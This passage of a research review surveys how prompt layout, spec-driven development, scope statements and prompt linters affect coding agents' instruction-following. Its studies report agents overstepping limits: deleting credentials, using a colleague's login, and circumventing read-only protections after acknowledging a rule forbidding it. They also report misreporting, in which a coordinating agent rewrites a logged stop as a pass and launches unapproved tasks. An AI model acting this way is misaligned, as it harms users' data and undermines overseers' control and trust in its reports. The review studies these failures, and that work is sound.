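In Vasileva's tests, asking a model to plan before it wrote made no difference. Letting it correct its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the number of rules it could handle by only one or two. Eliav recommends redesigning any prompt that reaches about 40 rules, for example by splitting the rules between several steps, but hasn't tested whether splitting works.

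### What the vendors recommend

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all recommend XML tags for complex prompts, according to *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a coding assistant. The assistant's own instructions have tags for sections such as identity, tool rules, workflow and testing. The stated reason is that tags make the boundaries between sections clear, so a model is less likely to apply an instruction from one section to another. *Imprompt* (2026), which proposes a language for programming with prompts, also cites Anthropic's guidance on tags.

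That reason is plausible, but most of the experiments on rule counts don't test it. Eliav's prompts contained only a list of rules and an essay topic, so a model was unlikely to mistake one part for another. A cleanup request that includes a colleague's email saying "just delete the lot" is riskier. The prompt could mark the email as background with tags or with a sentence such as "The email below is background, so don't act on it."

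Kataoka and colleagues' prompts combined a long manuscript with a checklist, and XML did no better than plain text. But a medical paper contains little that a model might mistake for an instruction.

The advice on position and length has little support either. McMillan notes that Anthropic recommends putting instructions at the end of a long prompt and that other guides recommend keeping instruction files under about 300 lines, but found no controlled test that had validated either recommendation by changing one feature at a time. The companies may have their own tests, and their advice is easy to follow, but a developer shouldn't expect tags or headings to make an agent follow all the rules in a list of 80.

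Layout matters more for models that haven't been trained to work as agents. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested base models, which are trained only to continue text, on agent tasks in several formats. The models did best when ordinary text was in Markdown and XML tags marked the actions and results. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded on 33% of first attempts with this mixture, compared with 27% for XML alone, and pure JSON did particularly badly. The models had to write in these formats as well as read them, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions' layout.

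Later training can be designed to reduce this sensitivity. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, was trained on nine combinations of formats for describing and calling tools, so that the models would learn what a tool does and not depend on one syntax. Such training may be one reason layout made so little difference in the newer tests.

### The cost of markup

Markup also adds tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and that providers usually charge for. Eliav wrote the same invented facts in all four layouts and found that prose took 22% more tokens than plain lines, Markdown 26% more and a table 37% more. The increase would probably be smaller for a list of rules, which needs only a bullet and perhaps a label for each rule.

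In K2-Horizon's training data, tool descriptions took 18.5% fewer tokens in Markdown than in JSON, and XML took 15.2% fewer than JSON. For descriptions of more than 1,000 tokens, Markdown saved only about 7%. The developers made Markdown the default because it used fewer tokens.

If plain instructions take 2,000 tokens, a 26% increase adds about 500, which hardly matters for one request. An agent that resends its instructions at each of 100 steps processes about 50,000 extra tokens, although providers often charge less for text they have already stored.

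Eliav also divided each layout's accuracy by its relative token count, but that calculation treats a mistake as no worse than a few extra tokens. When Claude Haiku had to find facts in a text of about 128,000 tokens, it answered 38.3% of the questions correctly in plain text and 81.7% in Markdown, and almost anyone would accept 26% more tokens for that gain. With Sonnet 5 and a text four times as long, Markdown scored 66.7% and plain text 86.7%, even though Markdown used more tokens.

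Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found in *The Format Tax* that asking for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX lowered the average accuracy of all six open-weight models they tested, while three newer closed models lost little or no accuracy. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), free-form answers scored about four points higher than JSON answers, and Markdown answers scored almost as high as free-form ones.

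## Do structured specifications help coding agents build what was asked?

On a real software project, an agent works from documents that describe what to build, sometimes in thousands of words. Since 2025, many developers have practiced spec-driven development, in which they write such a document, or have an agent draft it, before any code. Studies of this practice are closer to everyday work than tests that use lists of word rules, but they make it harder to tell whether the agent benefited from having a document at all, from the facts in it, or from its notation.

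### What the tools ask for

The best-known tools are Amazon's Kiro, GitHub's Spec Kit and Fission AI's OpenSpec. Each splits the work into Markdown documents, usually a description of what the software should do, a technical plan and a list of tasks. The developer supplies the aim, the agent normally drafts the documents, and the developer corrects them before the agent writes the code.

Kiro has three documents, for requirements, design and tasks. Böckeler's *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (2025) describes Kiro's requirements as user stories ("As a developer, I want ...") with Given/When/Then acceptance criteria. Spec Kit creates a new folder of documents for each change to the software and has a "constitution", a file of principles for the whole project. OpenSpec keeps one specification for each part of the system. It puts each change in a separate specification and merges it into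 the main one when the change is complete.

Part of the cleanup might look like this in OpenSpec's style:

```markdown
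## Purpose
Clear old experiment files out of the shared folder without losing work.

### Requirement: Archive old files
The agent MUST move a file from /shared/experiments to /archive/experiments
if the vision team owns it, nobody has modified it for at least 180 days,
and release.yaml does not name it.
The agent MUST leave every other file in place.

#### Scenario: The release still needs an old file
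- GIVEN a file that nobody has modified for 200 days
- AND release.yaml names the file
- WHEN the agent runs the cleanup
- THEN the file stays in /shared/experiments
```

The capitalised keywords come from RFC 2119, which defines them for internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD allows exceptions for a good reason, and MAY marks an option. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, interviewed a practitioner whose team writes "must" because an agent may treat "should" as optional, a reading that the RFC's definition partly supports.

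The format, like EARS and Gherkin, would have accepted the requirement without the 180 days. Claudino and colleagues point out that a template shows where information belongs but not whether there is enough of it.

### Rebuilding 200 programs

*SpecFirst* tested whether an agent builds a better program if it has to write a specification first. It used ProgramBench, a set of 200 command-line programs. For each one, the agent gets the documentation and a copy it can run but whose code it can't read. It must then write a program that behaves the same way, and hidden tests compare the two programs' output.

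In the usual setup, one agent reads the documentation, tries out the program and writes the code, in any order. SpecFirst divides the work between two agents that run on the same model. The first only investigates. It tries empty inputs, conflicting options and deliberate mistakes, and records what the program does in a document with six headings: overview, flags, input, output format, error patterns and edge cases. The second gets that document and the original materials, and writes the code.

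The table shows the average share of hidden tests that the new programs passed.

| Model | One agent | Specification first | Relative gain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | 21.3% | 48% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | 14.1% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0% | 65.1% | 10.4% | 130% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | 6.9% | 51% |

All four gains were statistically significant, though they ranged from only 2.7 to 7.2 percentage points. The difference was clearer among the programs that did best. With GPT-5.5, the share of programs that passed at least 90% of their tests rose from 5.5% to 16.5%.

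Some of the gain probably came from learning more about the original programs. Together, the two agents ran 58% to 60% of the programs' code while investigating, compared with 49% to 55% in the usual setup. The document may also have helped the agents use what they had found. Working alone on gomplate, a tool that fills in text templates, GPT-5.5 found the full list of function groups at its fourth step. It never mentioned six of the groups again and left all six out of the finished program, which failed 126 tests.

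The experiment can't separate the value of the specification from the value of the extra investigation. The researchers argue that a bigger budget wouldn't have helped the agents in the usual setup, because they stopped on their own, long before the step limit. But an agent that stops too early might still do better if its prompt told it to keep investigating. The comparison needs a third group that investigates for just as long and then writes the code without a specification.

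These agents also had an unusual advantage, because they could answer almost any question about what the new program should do by running a working one. To find out which error code to return, for example, an agent could trigger the error and see. An agent can't check a user's intentions this way, and no existing program would show what "old" means in the cleanup request. The results therefore apply best to jobs such as moving a system to a new programming language.

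### Free text, headings and OpenSpec

The researchers then compared three formats on 50 of the programs with GPT-5.4 mini. They changed only the paragraph of the prompt that described the document.

| Specification | Tests passed | Gain over none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | |
| Free-form | 60.7% | 4.8 points |
| OpenSpec | 61.7% | 5.8 points |
| Headed sections | 62.6% | 6.7 points |

The free-form specification, whose structure the agent chose, gave about 70% of the best format's gain. The six headings added another 1.9 points. With 50 programs, that difference could easily be chance, and *SpecFirst* reports no significance test for it. OpenSpec's keywords and scenarios had no visible advantage over plain headings.

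Even those 1.9 points aren't purely an effect of notation, because the agent investigated each program from scratch for each format. An agent that has to fill in a section on error patterns will probably look for errors.

The starting figure of 55.9% for the random sample of 50 programs is also strangely high. Without a specification, GPT-5.4 mini passed 39.1% of the tests on all 200 programs and 49.7% on those the benchmark rates as easy, so a random sample of 50 should hardly ever average 55.9%. The paper doesn't explain the gap, which makes the exact figures doubtful, and perhaps the ranking too.

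### When the specification adds few new facts

*Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) tested Spec Kit when the agent had less to discover about what the user wanted. Agents built 32 features in five existing open-source projects, working from a plain-language request for each feature. One version went straight to the code, while another followed the full Spec Kit sequence and first wrote a specification, a plan and a task list. The system approved every plan automatically, so no person corrected misunderstandings or supplied missing details.

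Claude Opus 4.6 judged the results on a scale from 1 to 5. The direct version averaged 3.46 and the Spec Kit version 3.51, although the Spec Kit version had up to 90 minutes per feature and the direct version only 40. The Spec Kit version scored lower on two of the five projects.

Taghavi and Bhavani blame "context blindness", meaning that a plan can be consistent and still refer to functions or files that the project doesn't have. They added steps that searched the project before each stage and checked the documents afterwards, which raised the score to 3.66. The improvement was statistically significant, but people who compared the two versions without knowing which was which more often preferred the one without the added steps. Of their 60 votes on six features, 19 favoured that version, 8 favoured the one with the added steps, and 33 were ties.

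Together with SpecFirst, this suggests that a specification helps mainly when writing it brings in facts the agent would otherwise lack. The two experiments used different tasks, models and scoring, so they are only loosely comparable. This interpretation does fit Onagh and Nayebi's result with human authors, where a template with many specific questions helped much more than a light one.

### What developers put in their specifications

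*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Google, draws on interviews with 21 practitioners, Reddit discussions and a collection of 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public repositories. Almost all the files date from 2025 or later. The collection overstates how many developers have adopted the practice, because 13,749 of the repositories come from one app-generating service. For most of the analysis, the researchers used a sample of 266 repositories that were more active and popular. OpenSpec files make up 78% of that sample.

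Nearly all the specifications contain requirements. About 78% also contain details of how to build the software, based on a language model's classification of 1,000 of them. Three quarters of those name specifics such as functions, file paths or library versions. The guidance for OpenSpec and Spec Kit is to leave implementation out of the specification, but users often had a reason to include it. Some didn't trust the agent with a complicated job, and others had to tell it about an internal interface or a business rule that it couldn't have guessed.

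Structured notation rarely covers a whole specification. A typical document is ordinary Markdown outside the acceptance criteria, with headings supplied by the tool. Half of the Spec Kit specifications still contain the word "(mandatory)", which the template prints beside some headings. The collection flags files that contain EARS or Gherkin sentences, but the researchers leave how common they are to later work.

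### More reliable agents, at a price

Eighteen of the 21 interviewees said that specifications made their agents more reliable. Users of the tools reported less debugging and rework, and said their agents could handle longer tasks with less supervision. However, the models were improving at the same time, and the interviewees couldn't separate the two effects. One team that had used the method for months wrote on Reddit that they "couldn't prove it improved the code".

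The same team found that runs with a specification typically used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. Many interviewees thought the extra planning was worth it because it reduced later rework and review. They may be right, but *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* does not measure this.

Someone also has to read the specifications. Seven interviewees read every one in full, seven skimmed them or read parts, and five left the review mainly to other agents. Reading only part of a specification is riskier when the same agent also writes the code and the tests.

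Templates can make specifications worse to read. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. One story called for a function that would "handle edge cases gracefully", which fits the template but doesn't specify the cases or what should happen in them. She found Spec Kit's documents repetitive and would rather have reviewed the code.

Teams also have to keep the documents current. Suppose a specification requires a login session to expire after 30 minutes, and the team later changes the code to 60. If nobody updates the document, an agent that follows it may change the code back. Among the OpenSpec specifications that are meant to stay current, 47% had only one recorded commit (a saved change in the project's history), though some of those may not have needed an update.

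Implementation details probably make this worse. Renaming a function doesn't change what the software should do, but it makes every specification that names the function outdated. Adding such details to help one agent may therefore mislead the next, unless the team keeps them in a separate, disposable document.

### Departing from a detailed specification

In Böckeler's trials, agents often failed to follow all their instructions, despite the many files and checklists. In one case, Spec Kit's research step produced useful notes about classes that already existed. The agent later mistook these notes for a description of what to build and created all the classes again.

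A better format might prevent this misreading. A description of existing code can look much like a request for new code, especially after several rounds of summarising, and a fixed label such as "already exists, do not create" would distinguish them. OpenSpec does something similar by putting new requirements under the heading "Added requirements". An author could also write the same warning in a sentence, and nobody seems to have tested whether agents follow the label more reliably than the sentence.

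Many other departures have nothing to do with ambiguity. The *SpecFirst* researchers examined 50 failed tests from their two-agent setup:

| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The specification was right and complete, but the code didn't follow it | 52% |
| The specification was too imprecise | 26% |
| The specification left the behaviour out | 10% |
| The specification was wrong | 4% |
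| The test environment caused the failure | 8% |

So 40% of the failures came from the content of the specification. In one example of imprecision, the document recorded that bad input causes an error but did not give the error code or where the message should appear, and the second agent guessed both wrong. Including those details would have fixed the problem in any notation. The 52% are harder to fix by rewriting the specification. For instance, some programs accepted an option and then ignored it, although the specification described its effect correctly.

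Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied a workflow with much stricter documents by analysing logs from nine features that they had worked on themselves with Claude Code, including software, books and their own paper. A person had to approve each document before the next stage. A coordinating agent then gave each task to a fresh agent, which saw only that task and a list of the files it could change. Nearly all of these controls were written instructions that no program enforced.

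The fresh agents mostly kept to their lists, but the coordinating agent was less dependable. After each group of tasks, it had to compare the project's files with an earlier inventory and stop if it found a change that no task had declared. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks. Most of the changes came from cloud-storage software or the researchers' own requests. The agent stopped work in only four of the 11 cases, and in another it logged a stop and then tried to rewrite the entry as a pass. The fresh agents had little to interpret in a list of permitted files, whereas the coordinating agent had to decide whether a rule applied to an awkward case, and it usually decided to continue.

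A vague chat message sent during the work can also override an approved specification, even a carefully written one. In one book project, the coordinating agent asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. The researchers told it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as permission to replace the figures and added four tasks to the approved list. A reviewing agent warned that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the coordinating agent edited them and started them within two minutes. The researchers later ordered it to undo the replacement.

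The study has no comparison group, and its authors designed the workflow, so it can't show how many mistakes the documents prevented. It does show where written instructions failed in practice.

### Standing instruction files

Many repositories also contain a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for every session, such as coding conventions or the command that runs the tests, while a specification normally covers one feature or change. The experiments by McMillan and by Tsuchida and colleagues measured how often agents follow a rule in one of these standing files, but following a rule is only useful if the rule is still correct.

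Abdo and Brom cite a 2026 experiment in which Xu and Wu ran Claude Code and Codex CLI 320 times on projects with outdated instruction files. When no other instruction corrected the file, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed it instead of the existing code, and the result no longer matched the project.

This complicates a common response to agents that depart from the specification. Reddit users in the Carnegie Mellon and Google study wrote more of their unstated conventions into instruction files, which should help when the agent lacked the information. But somebody has to keep every added convention current, and the agent may not follow all the rules in a longer list. Rewriting an outdated convention in EARS or with a MUST wouldn't correct it, and might make the agent follow it more strictly.

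### A specification that the agent never reads

Better specifications seem to go together with better projects. Claudino and colleagues scored the documents of 114 repositories on ten qualities. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the top third and 20.4% in the bottom third. But the top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom third, so good specifications may just be a sign of larger, better organised teams. Results for bug density in the code were mixed, and the researchers treat all these associations as hypotheses. Their overall score also combines qualities of wording, such as putting one requirement in each statement, with qualities of content, such as completeness.

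*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* suggests that much of the benefit may come from the developer having to work out the goal before handing over the task. Several interviewees noticed gaps in their own thinking when they read the agent's draft. If this planning is the main benefit, any habit that makes people plan first should help about as much, whatever the notation.

They propose an experiment that could test this. One group of developers would write a specification and give it to the agent, a second would write one but withhold it, and a third would write none. If withholding the specification made little difference, most of the gain would come from writing it, which would clarify the developers' thinking and so could help them give better prompts and notice more mistakes. A fourth group would give the agent the same specification rewritten as ordinary paragraphs,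 to show whether the notation adds anything.

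## Does a formally worded scope stop an agent from doing more than it was asked?

An agent can pass its scenarios and still do other things, so an author may add a scope statement to the instruction, specifying which objects and actions are permitted or forbidden. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether these statements work, and one tested whether formal wording makes them work better.

### How researchers measure overreach

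Qu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a folder of five files and a casual request to tidy it up. Two of the files are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, looks like junk but holds the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agent products given the request deleted the credentials. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

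A test that only checked whether the junk was gone would have passed that run, so Qu and colleagues gave each scenario two sets of checks, one for completing the task and one for "traps", actions the scenario's designers had marked as off-limits. A program logged the agent's commands and file edits and compared the folder before and after the run. A run counted as overeager if the agent set off at least one trap. The researchers also ran each scenario with scripted cautious and reckless behaviour, and kept it only if the cautious script set off fewer traps.

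The result still depends on what the designers counted as overeager. When two people reviewed 50 of the runs, one judged 15 of them overeager and the other 19, while the program had flagged 25.

The percentage of overeager runs also depends on the scoring rule. Qu and colleagues ran 500 scenarios in each of four products, and some of the same researchers later ran the *SNARE* benchmark on the same four. The table shows the results with Sonnet 4.6 as the underlying model.

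| Product | Original benchmark | *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7 | 19.6 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4 | 11.0 |
| Codex CLI | 5.4 | 11.2 |
| OpenHands | 1.1 | 42.8 |

OpenHands went from the best result to the worst. *SNARE* also counts a run as overeager if the agent adds or deletes any file that the scenario didn't provide for, even if the user would have accepted the change. It then runs more scenarios of the kinds that have already provoked overreach.

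Qu and colleagues attributed OpenHands' low rates to its asking before it continues. That explanation is doubtful, because they had turned off confirmation prompts in every product, and OpenHands still completed more tasks than the others. The choice of product may matter a great deal, but these two benchmarks don't show which one is safer. They also don't show how often agents overreach in ordinary work, because their designers built the scenarios to provoke it.

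### Taking the scope statement away

Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of each prompt for a smaller set of 76 scenarios. The versions were identical except that only one contained a block, headed "Scope of consent", that spelled out what the agent was allowed to do. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Overeager with the block | Overeager without it | Increase |
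|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% | 17.1 points |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% | 17.2 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% | 11.9 points |

Qu and colleagues see this as a problem for benchmarks because, in their view, an agent given a stated scope matches its actions to that text and no longer has to work out the boundary for itself. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, repeats this interpretation. But people who write scope statements want the agent to match its actions to the text, so the result is good news for them.

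The experiment can't show whether the form of a scope statement matters, because removing the block took away the permissions as well as the heading and layout. In terms of the four-way comparison from the start of this report, it mostly measures the effect of the facts. An ordinary sentence with the same permissions might have worked just as well.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 76 scenarios were a hand-picked pilot. When the researchers repeated the MiniMax runs without the block, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In the main set of 500 scenarios, which also varied in several other ways, GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4% of those with no scope statement and 11.8% of those with an explicit one. For MiniMax-M2.7, the figures were 13.2% and 10.1%.

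Neither difference was statistically significant. Each group had a different set of only about 170 scenarios, so the margin of error on each difference is roughly 7 points. A moderate benefit is still possible, but an average benefit of 17 points looks unlikely.

### Most overreach breaks a rule that nobody stated

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept each task the same and changed only how much the request specified. They wrote 32 versions of the request for each of 69 routine software operations, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether they said the action would affect a shared or production system.

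How clearly the request identified the target mattered most. When the request named the target uniquely, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. When the request used a vague phrase such as "the old one", that share fell to 8.6%, and the share of runs in which the agent went beyond the necessary scope rose from 31.4% to 87.0%. Making the action less clear had a smaller effect, lowering the success rate from 50.9% to 29.4%.

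Saying that the action would affect a shared or production system made almost no difference. Agents acted in 64.0% of runs with that statement and 65.5% of runs without it, and their decisions were correct about equally often. Someone writing instructions therefore can't expect "careful, this is production" to replace naming the files.

Agents could have asked which target the user meant, but how often they did depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% to 45% of its runs, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. The product also mattered, as the same OpenAI model asked three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex as in OpenCode, an open-source alternative.

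In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of supplying the missing rules. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks that involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting branches or stored files. The agents attempted 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 of which broke rules that were in neither the request nor the output of the agent's tools.

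In one case, the user asked the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets, and the agent tried to delete some that belonged to another user. The benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. Most of this overreach therefore came from the agent guessing at the limits of the request, and no notation could have made it follow a rule that the request left out. But the benchmark's requests are deliberately ambiguous about scope, so unstated rules may account for a smaller share of overreach in ordinary requests.

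The researchers then added one scope statement to each request and ran the tasks again. For the file cleanup, the statement allowed the agent to delete only files that were in the development environment, owned by a user called alex, and part of the authentication component. It didn't list the files, so the agent still had to find the ones that met these conditions.

| Agent | Tasks with out-of-scope changes, before | After | Correct final state, before | After |
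|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 128 | 0 | 25% | 94% |
| Codex | 54 of 128 | 0 | 34% | 99% |
| Qwen Code | 24 of 128 | 0 | 21% | 49% |

In the 384 new runs, no agent attempted an action that the researchers labelled out of scope. Qwen Code left many tasks unfinished because it kept trying to write to memory files it wasn't allowed to change. The statements also improved the decisions of the separate models that approve or block these agents' actions. Fewer wrongly blocked actions may explain part of the rise in correct final states.

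Zero failures in 128 tasks doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If an agent goes out of scope with probability *p* on each task, it gets through all 128 without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^128. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/128) ≈ 2.3%

An agent at that limit would still go out of scope about five times in 200 tasks. The calculation also treats the tasks as independent, but they came from only four families and shared eight scope statements, so the real uncertainty is larger.

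The bigger caveat is that Yang and colleagues took the scope statements from the answer key, so every statement was complete and correct. Someone writing a real scope statement would have to find out who owns what and remember to mention it. They didn't test partial or mistaken statements, but they cite another 2026 experiment in which the only clarification was which environment the request meant. Agents there still acted on wrong targets in 40% to 49% of the runs in which they changed anything.

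In a smaller study, *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (Eun, Lee and colleagues, 2026), one agent wrote a machine-readable "boundary contract" for each of 40 maintenance tasks in a company's software. The contract marked files as editable, inspect-only, required or protected, and this information was not copied from the answers. A second agent received the request with or without the contract and did the work.

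| Result over 40 tasks | Request only | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary edits | 56 | 22 |
| Necessary edits left out | 62 | 34 |
| Fully acceptable patches | 9 | 18 |

The contract helped, but many of the errors remained, and some patches failed because the boundary was too narrow. A team writing its own scope statements would probably see results closer to these, although the study used one agent and ran each task only once per condition. The contract had a strict format, but it also specified which files the agent should change. Eun and colleagues didn't test the same information written as a paragraph, so the format may have contributed nothing.

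Yang and colleagues' results leave even less room for a formal notation to help. Their scope statements were in ordinary prose, and agents given them took no out-of-scope actions. On those tasks, a stricter notation could have helped only by getting an author to write a scope statement before the run.

### The same boundary in casual and formal wording

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) made the most direct comparison of wording. It tested eight models on 30 security-testing tasks, in which an agent looks for weaknesses in a website with the owner's permission. In one task, the agent has an ordinary user's account on a helpdesk site and must find out whether that account can read a code in a restricted ticket. The agent is allowed to try to open the ticket, but not to change the ticket's owner.

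Each task had three versions. The casual version put the limits in a short message, such as "avoid changing ticket ownership" in the helpdesk task. The formal version was a brief with separate headings for what was in scope, what was out of scope, and the rules of engagement. The third version had no scope limits and explicitly allowed the agent to use any means.

In every task, the agent could get the code only by violating the scope, so any agent that handed in the code had violated it. Agents could also violate the scope without handing in a code, so another language model checked the remaining transcripts for violations.

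Averaged over the eight models, agents handed in the code in 49.7% of runs without a scope and 15.8% with one. Part of that 34-point drop reflects the explicit permission in the unrestricted version. On the same measure, the casual wording did only 0.4 points better than the formal one.

The next table includes the violations the second model found. It shows how often each model broke the scope, and how many percentage points more often it did so with the casual wording than with the formal one. A negative difference means the model broke the scope more often with the formal wording.

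| Model | Runs that broke the scope | Casual minus formal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.6% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 57.2% | −7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | +1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.4% | −1.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 35.0% | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.0% | +11.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 24.4% | −1.1 |
| Trinity Large | 13.3% | −6.7 |
| All eight | 38.8% | −0.4 |

The 95% confidence interval for the pooled difference runs from −5.0 to +4.2 points, so the data are consistent with a small average advantage for either wording. Even at the end of the interval that most favours the formal brief, it would have prevented only about a tenth of the violations. Caldwell and colleagues call the two wordings equivalent because the interval stays within 5 points of zero, but they chose that margin after they had the results.

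Opus 4.8 had the largest of the eight differences between wordings, breaking the scope in 32 of 90 runs with the casual wording and 22 of 90 with the formal one. That difference of about 11 points is within the margin of error, which is about 13 points if the runs are independent. The eight differences vary about as much as one would expect from chance alone, though Caldwell and colleagues could be right that the wording affects individual models in opposite directions and that these effects cancel out. The models differed by more than 50 points in how often they broke the scope, so the choice of model matters far more than the wording.

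The two versions also differed in content. The formal brief added a list of rules of engagement, while the casual message in the helpdesk task told the agent to work "through normal helpdesk access", which is itself a hint about scope. These differences could have hidden a small effect of the wording or made it look as if there was one. The formal brief was also written in ordinary language under headings, and nobody seems to have run a comparable test with EARS sentences or a controlled natural language.

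These violation rates are probably much higher than a typical user would see, because the agents hit dead ends, whereas in most real work an agent can finish the job without breaking a rule. Wording might matter more when the agent has an acceptable alternative and only needs a reminder. The tasks also resembled a well-known kind of hacking contest, so some models may have acted as if they were being tested or playing a game.

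### Requirements and recommendations

Formal wording sometimes changes how strict a rule is. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) varied the verb in a regulation, with 25 runs for each combination of verb and enforcement level. Under the weakest enforcement, Grok complied in every run when the regulation used "expects", in 8% when it used "recommends", and in none when it used "encourages". Under the strongest enforcement, it complied at least 92% of the time with each of these verbs. DeepSeek's compliance under weak enforcement fell less sharply, from 96% with "expects" to 78% with "recommends".

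These verbs differ in meaning as well as tone. A recommendation leaves the decision to the reader, so a model that declines to follow one hasn't misread it. If someone writes "ideally, don't touch the release files" when no exception is acceptable, they have stated the wrong rule. A notation that requires a choice between MUST and SHOULD could help them catch that mistake, but it adds nothing for an author who already writes "don't touch the release files". *ScopeBench* suggests that a polite verb isn't always a problem, since "avoid" appeared in a casual version and the casual versions did no worse on average.

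### Scope in realistic coding sessions

Most of these benchmarks use artificial tasks, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Lim and Neo tried to avoid this by starting from 100 real coding sessions. They cut each session partway through and had another model continue it, simulating both the user and the computer. They ran 900 audits across three agents, and in each audit the agent faced one of three situations. A judge reviewed a sample of 90 and found the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals.

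| Situation | What counted as overreach | Cases per 100, across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks only "how" and "why" questions | The agent changes files | 6 to 31 |
| A file the agent needs to edit is read-only | The agent gets around the protection | 87 to 94 |
| The agent's own login fails and a colleague's is nearby | The agent uses the colleague's login | 1 to 6 |

Overall, the overreach was milder than the middle row suggests. On a 1-to-10 scale of how far the agent exceeded its mandate and how much harm that could do, the three models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5, and about seven in ten runs got the lowest score. The low rate for the colleague's login is less reassuring, because in some of those runs the agent never came across the login.

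A file may be read-only because somebody locked it on purpose or because its permissions were set by mistake, and an agent that assumes a mistake will try to fix it. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the 100 read-only sessions with a rule in the project's instruction file that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions.

GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, though by the same calculation as before, zero in 100 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Like Yang and colleagues' scope statements, the rule was written in plain prose and specified something the agents had been deciding for themselves.

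Kimi K3 still got around the protection in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it acknowledged the rule in its reasoning, concluded "I need to work around it", and tried several times to do so. In another, it first tried to unlock the file, then reread the rule and put its change in a different file. In the first session, Kimi restated the rule correctly before breaking it, so rewording the rule as "The agent shall not modify a read-only file" would hardly have helped. A program that rejects the edit would have prevented the change, provided the agent couldn't switch it off.

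## What can programs check once instructions follow a grammar?

Constrained languages may be useful mainly because programs can process them, for example to reject forbidden edits. How the model reads them may contribute very little to the benefit.

The evidence partly supports this argument. Programs catch mistakes that models miss, or detect but don't act on. But many newer tools use a language model to translate ordinary prose into logic or tests, so an author can often use them without learning a constrained language.

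### Linting a prompt

Xing and colleagues wrote a linter for CNL-P, their prompt language. The linter parses the prompt into a tree, with the labelled blocks as branches and the commands below them. It then goes through the tree several times to list the declared variables, record where each one gets its value, and check that later references and types match the list.

Suppose the author of the CNL-P cleanup prompt makes two mistakes in one condition:

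```
[IF_BLOCK <REF> _state </REF> is "stale"]
```

The variable's real name is `_status`, so a linter can report that `_state` doesn't exist. A model would probably guess the right variable, so the author would never learn of the mistake. The wrong value, "stale", is harder to catch. The prompt allows only "old", "current" and "unclear", but CNL-P's grammar treats the words after the reference as free description, so its type rules don't cover them.

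To test the linter, Xing and colleagues identified 14 kinds of checking task by comparing CNL-P with the errors that compilers report. They used three error templates and GPT-4o to produce 47 faulty prompts. The linter found all 47 errors and reported no false ones. GPT-4o got both the location and the cause right in 36 cases (76.6%) and sometimes reported errors that weren't there. It missed the error every time in one prompt where the user's region was "JP" but the tool accepted only five other countries.

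This test is small, and it favors the linter because the errors came from templates that the linter's own designers wrote. The perfect score therefore doesn't show how many of people's real mistakes it would catch. GPT-4o is also from 2024, and current models would probably do better. The linter is only partly an ordinary program, because a language model parses the worker block, which contains all the steps.

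Type checking can't detect a value that has the right type but the wrong meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a fitness assistant asks which workout the user wants, then passes the answer, such as "cardio", to a diet planner as the user's "preference". The linter accepts this because the planner expects text and "cardio" is text. A longer version of the same prompt asks separately about dietary preferences, which is presumably what the planner needs.

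Linters also need all the relevant text in one place. *λ_A* (2026), which proposes a formal language for combining agents, tested a linter on 835 agent configuration files from GitHub, and only 54% of the linter's warnings were correct. The warning about an empty system prompt was correct in only 11 of 28 cases, because many developers had put the prompt in Python code elsewhere.

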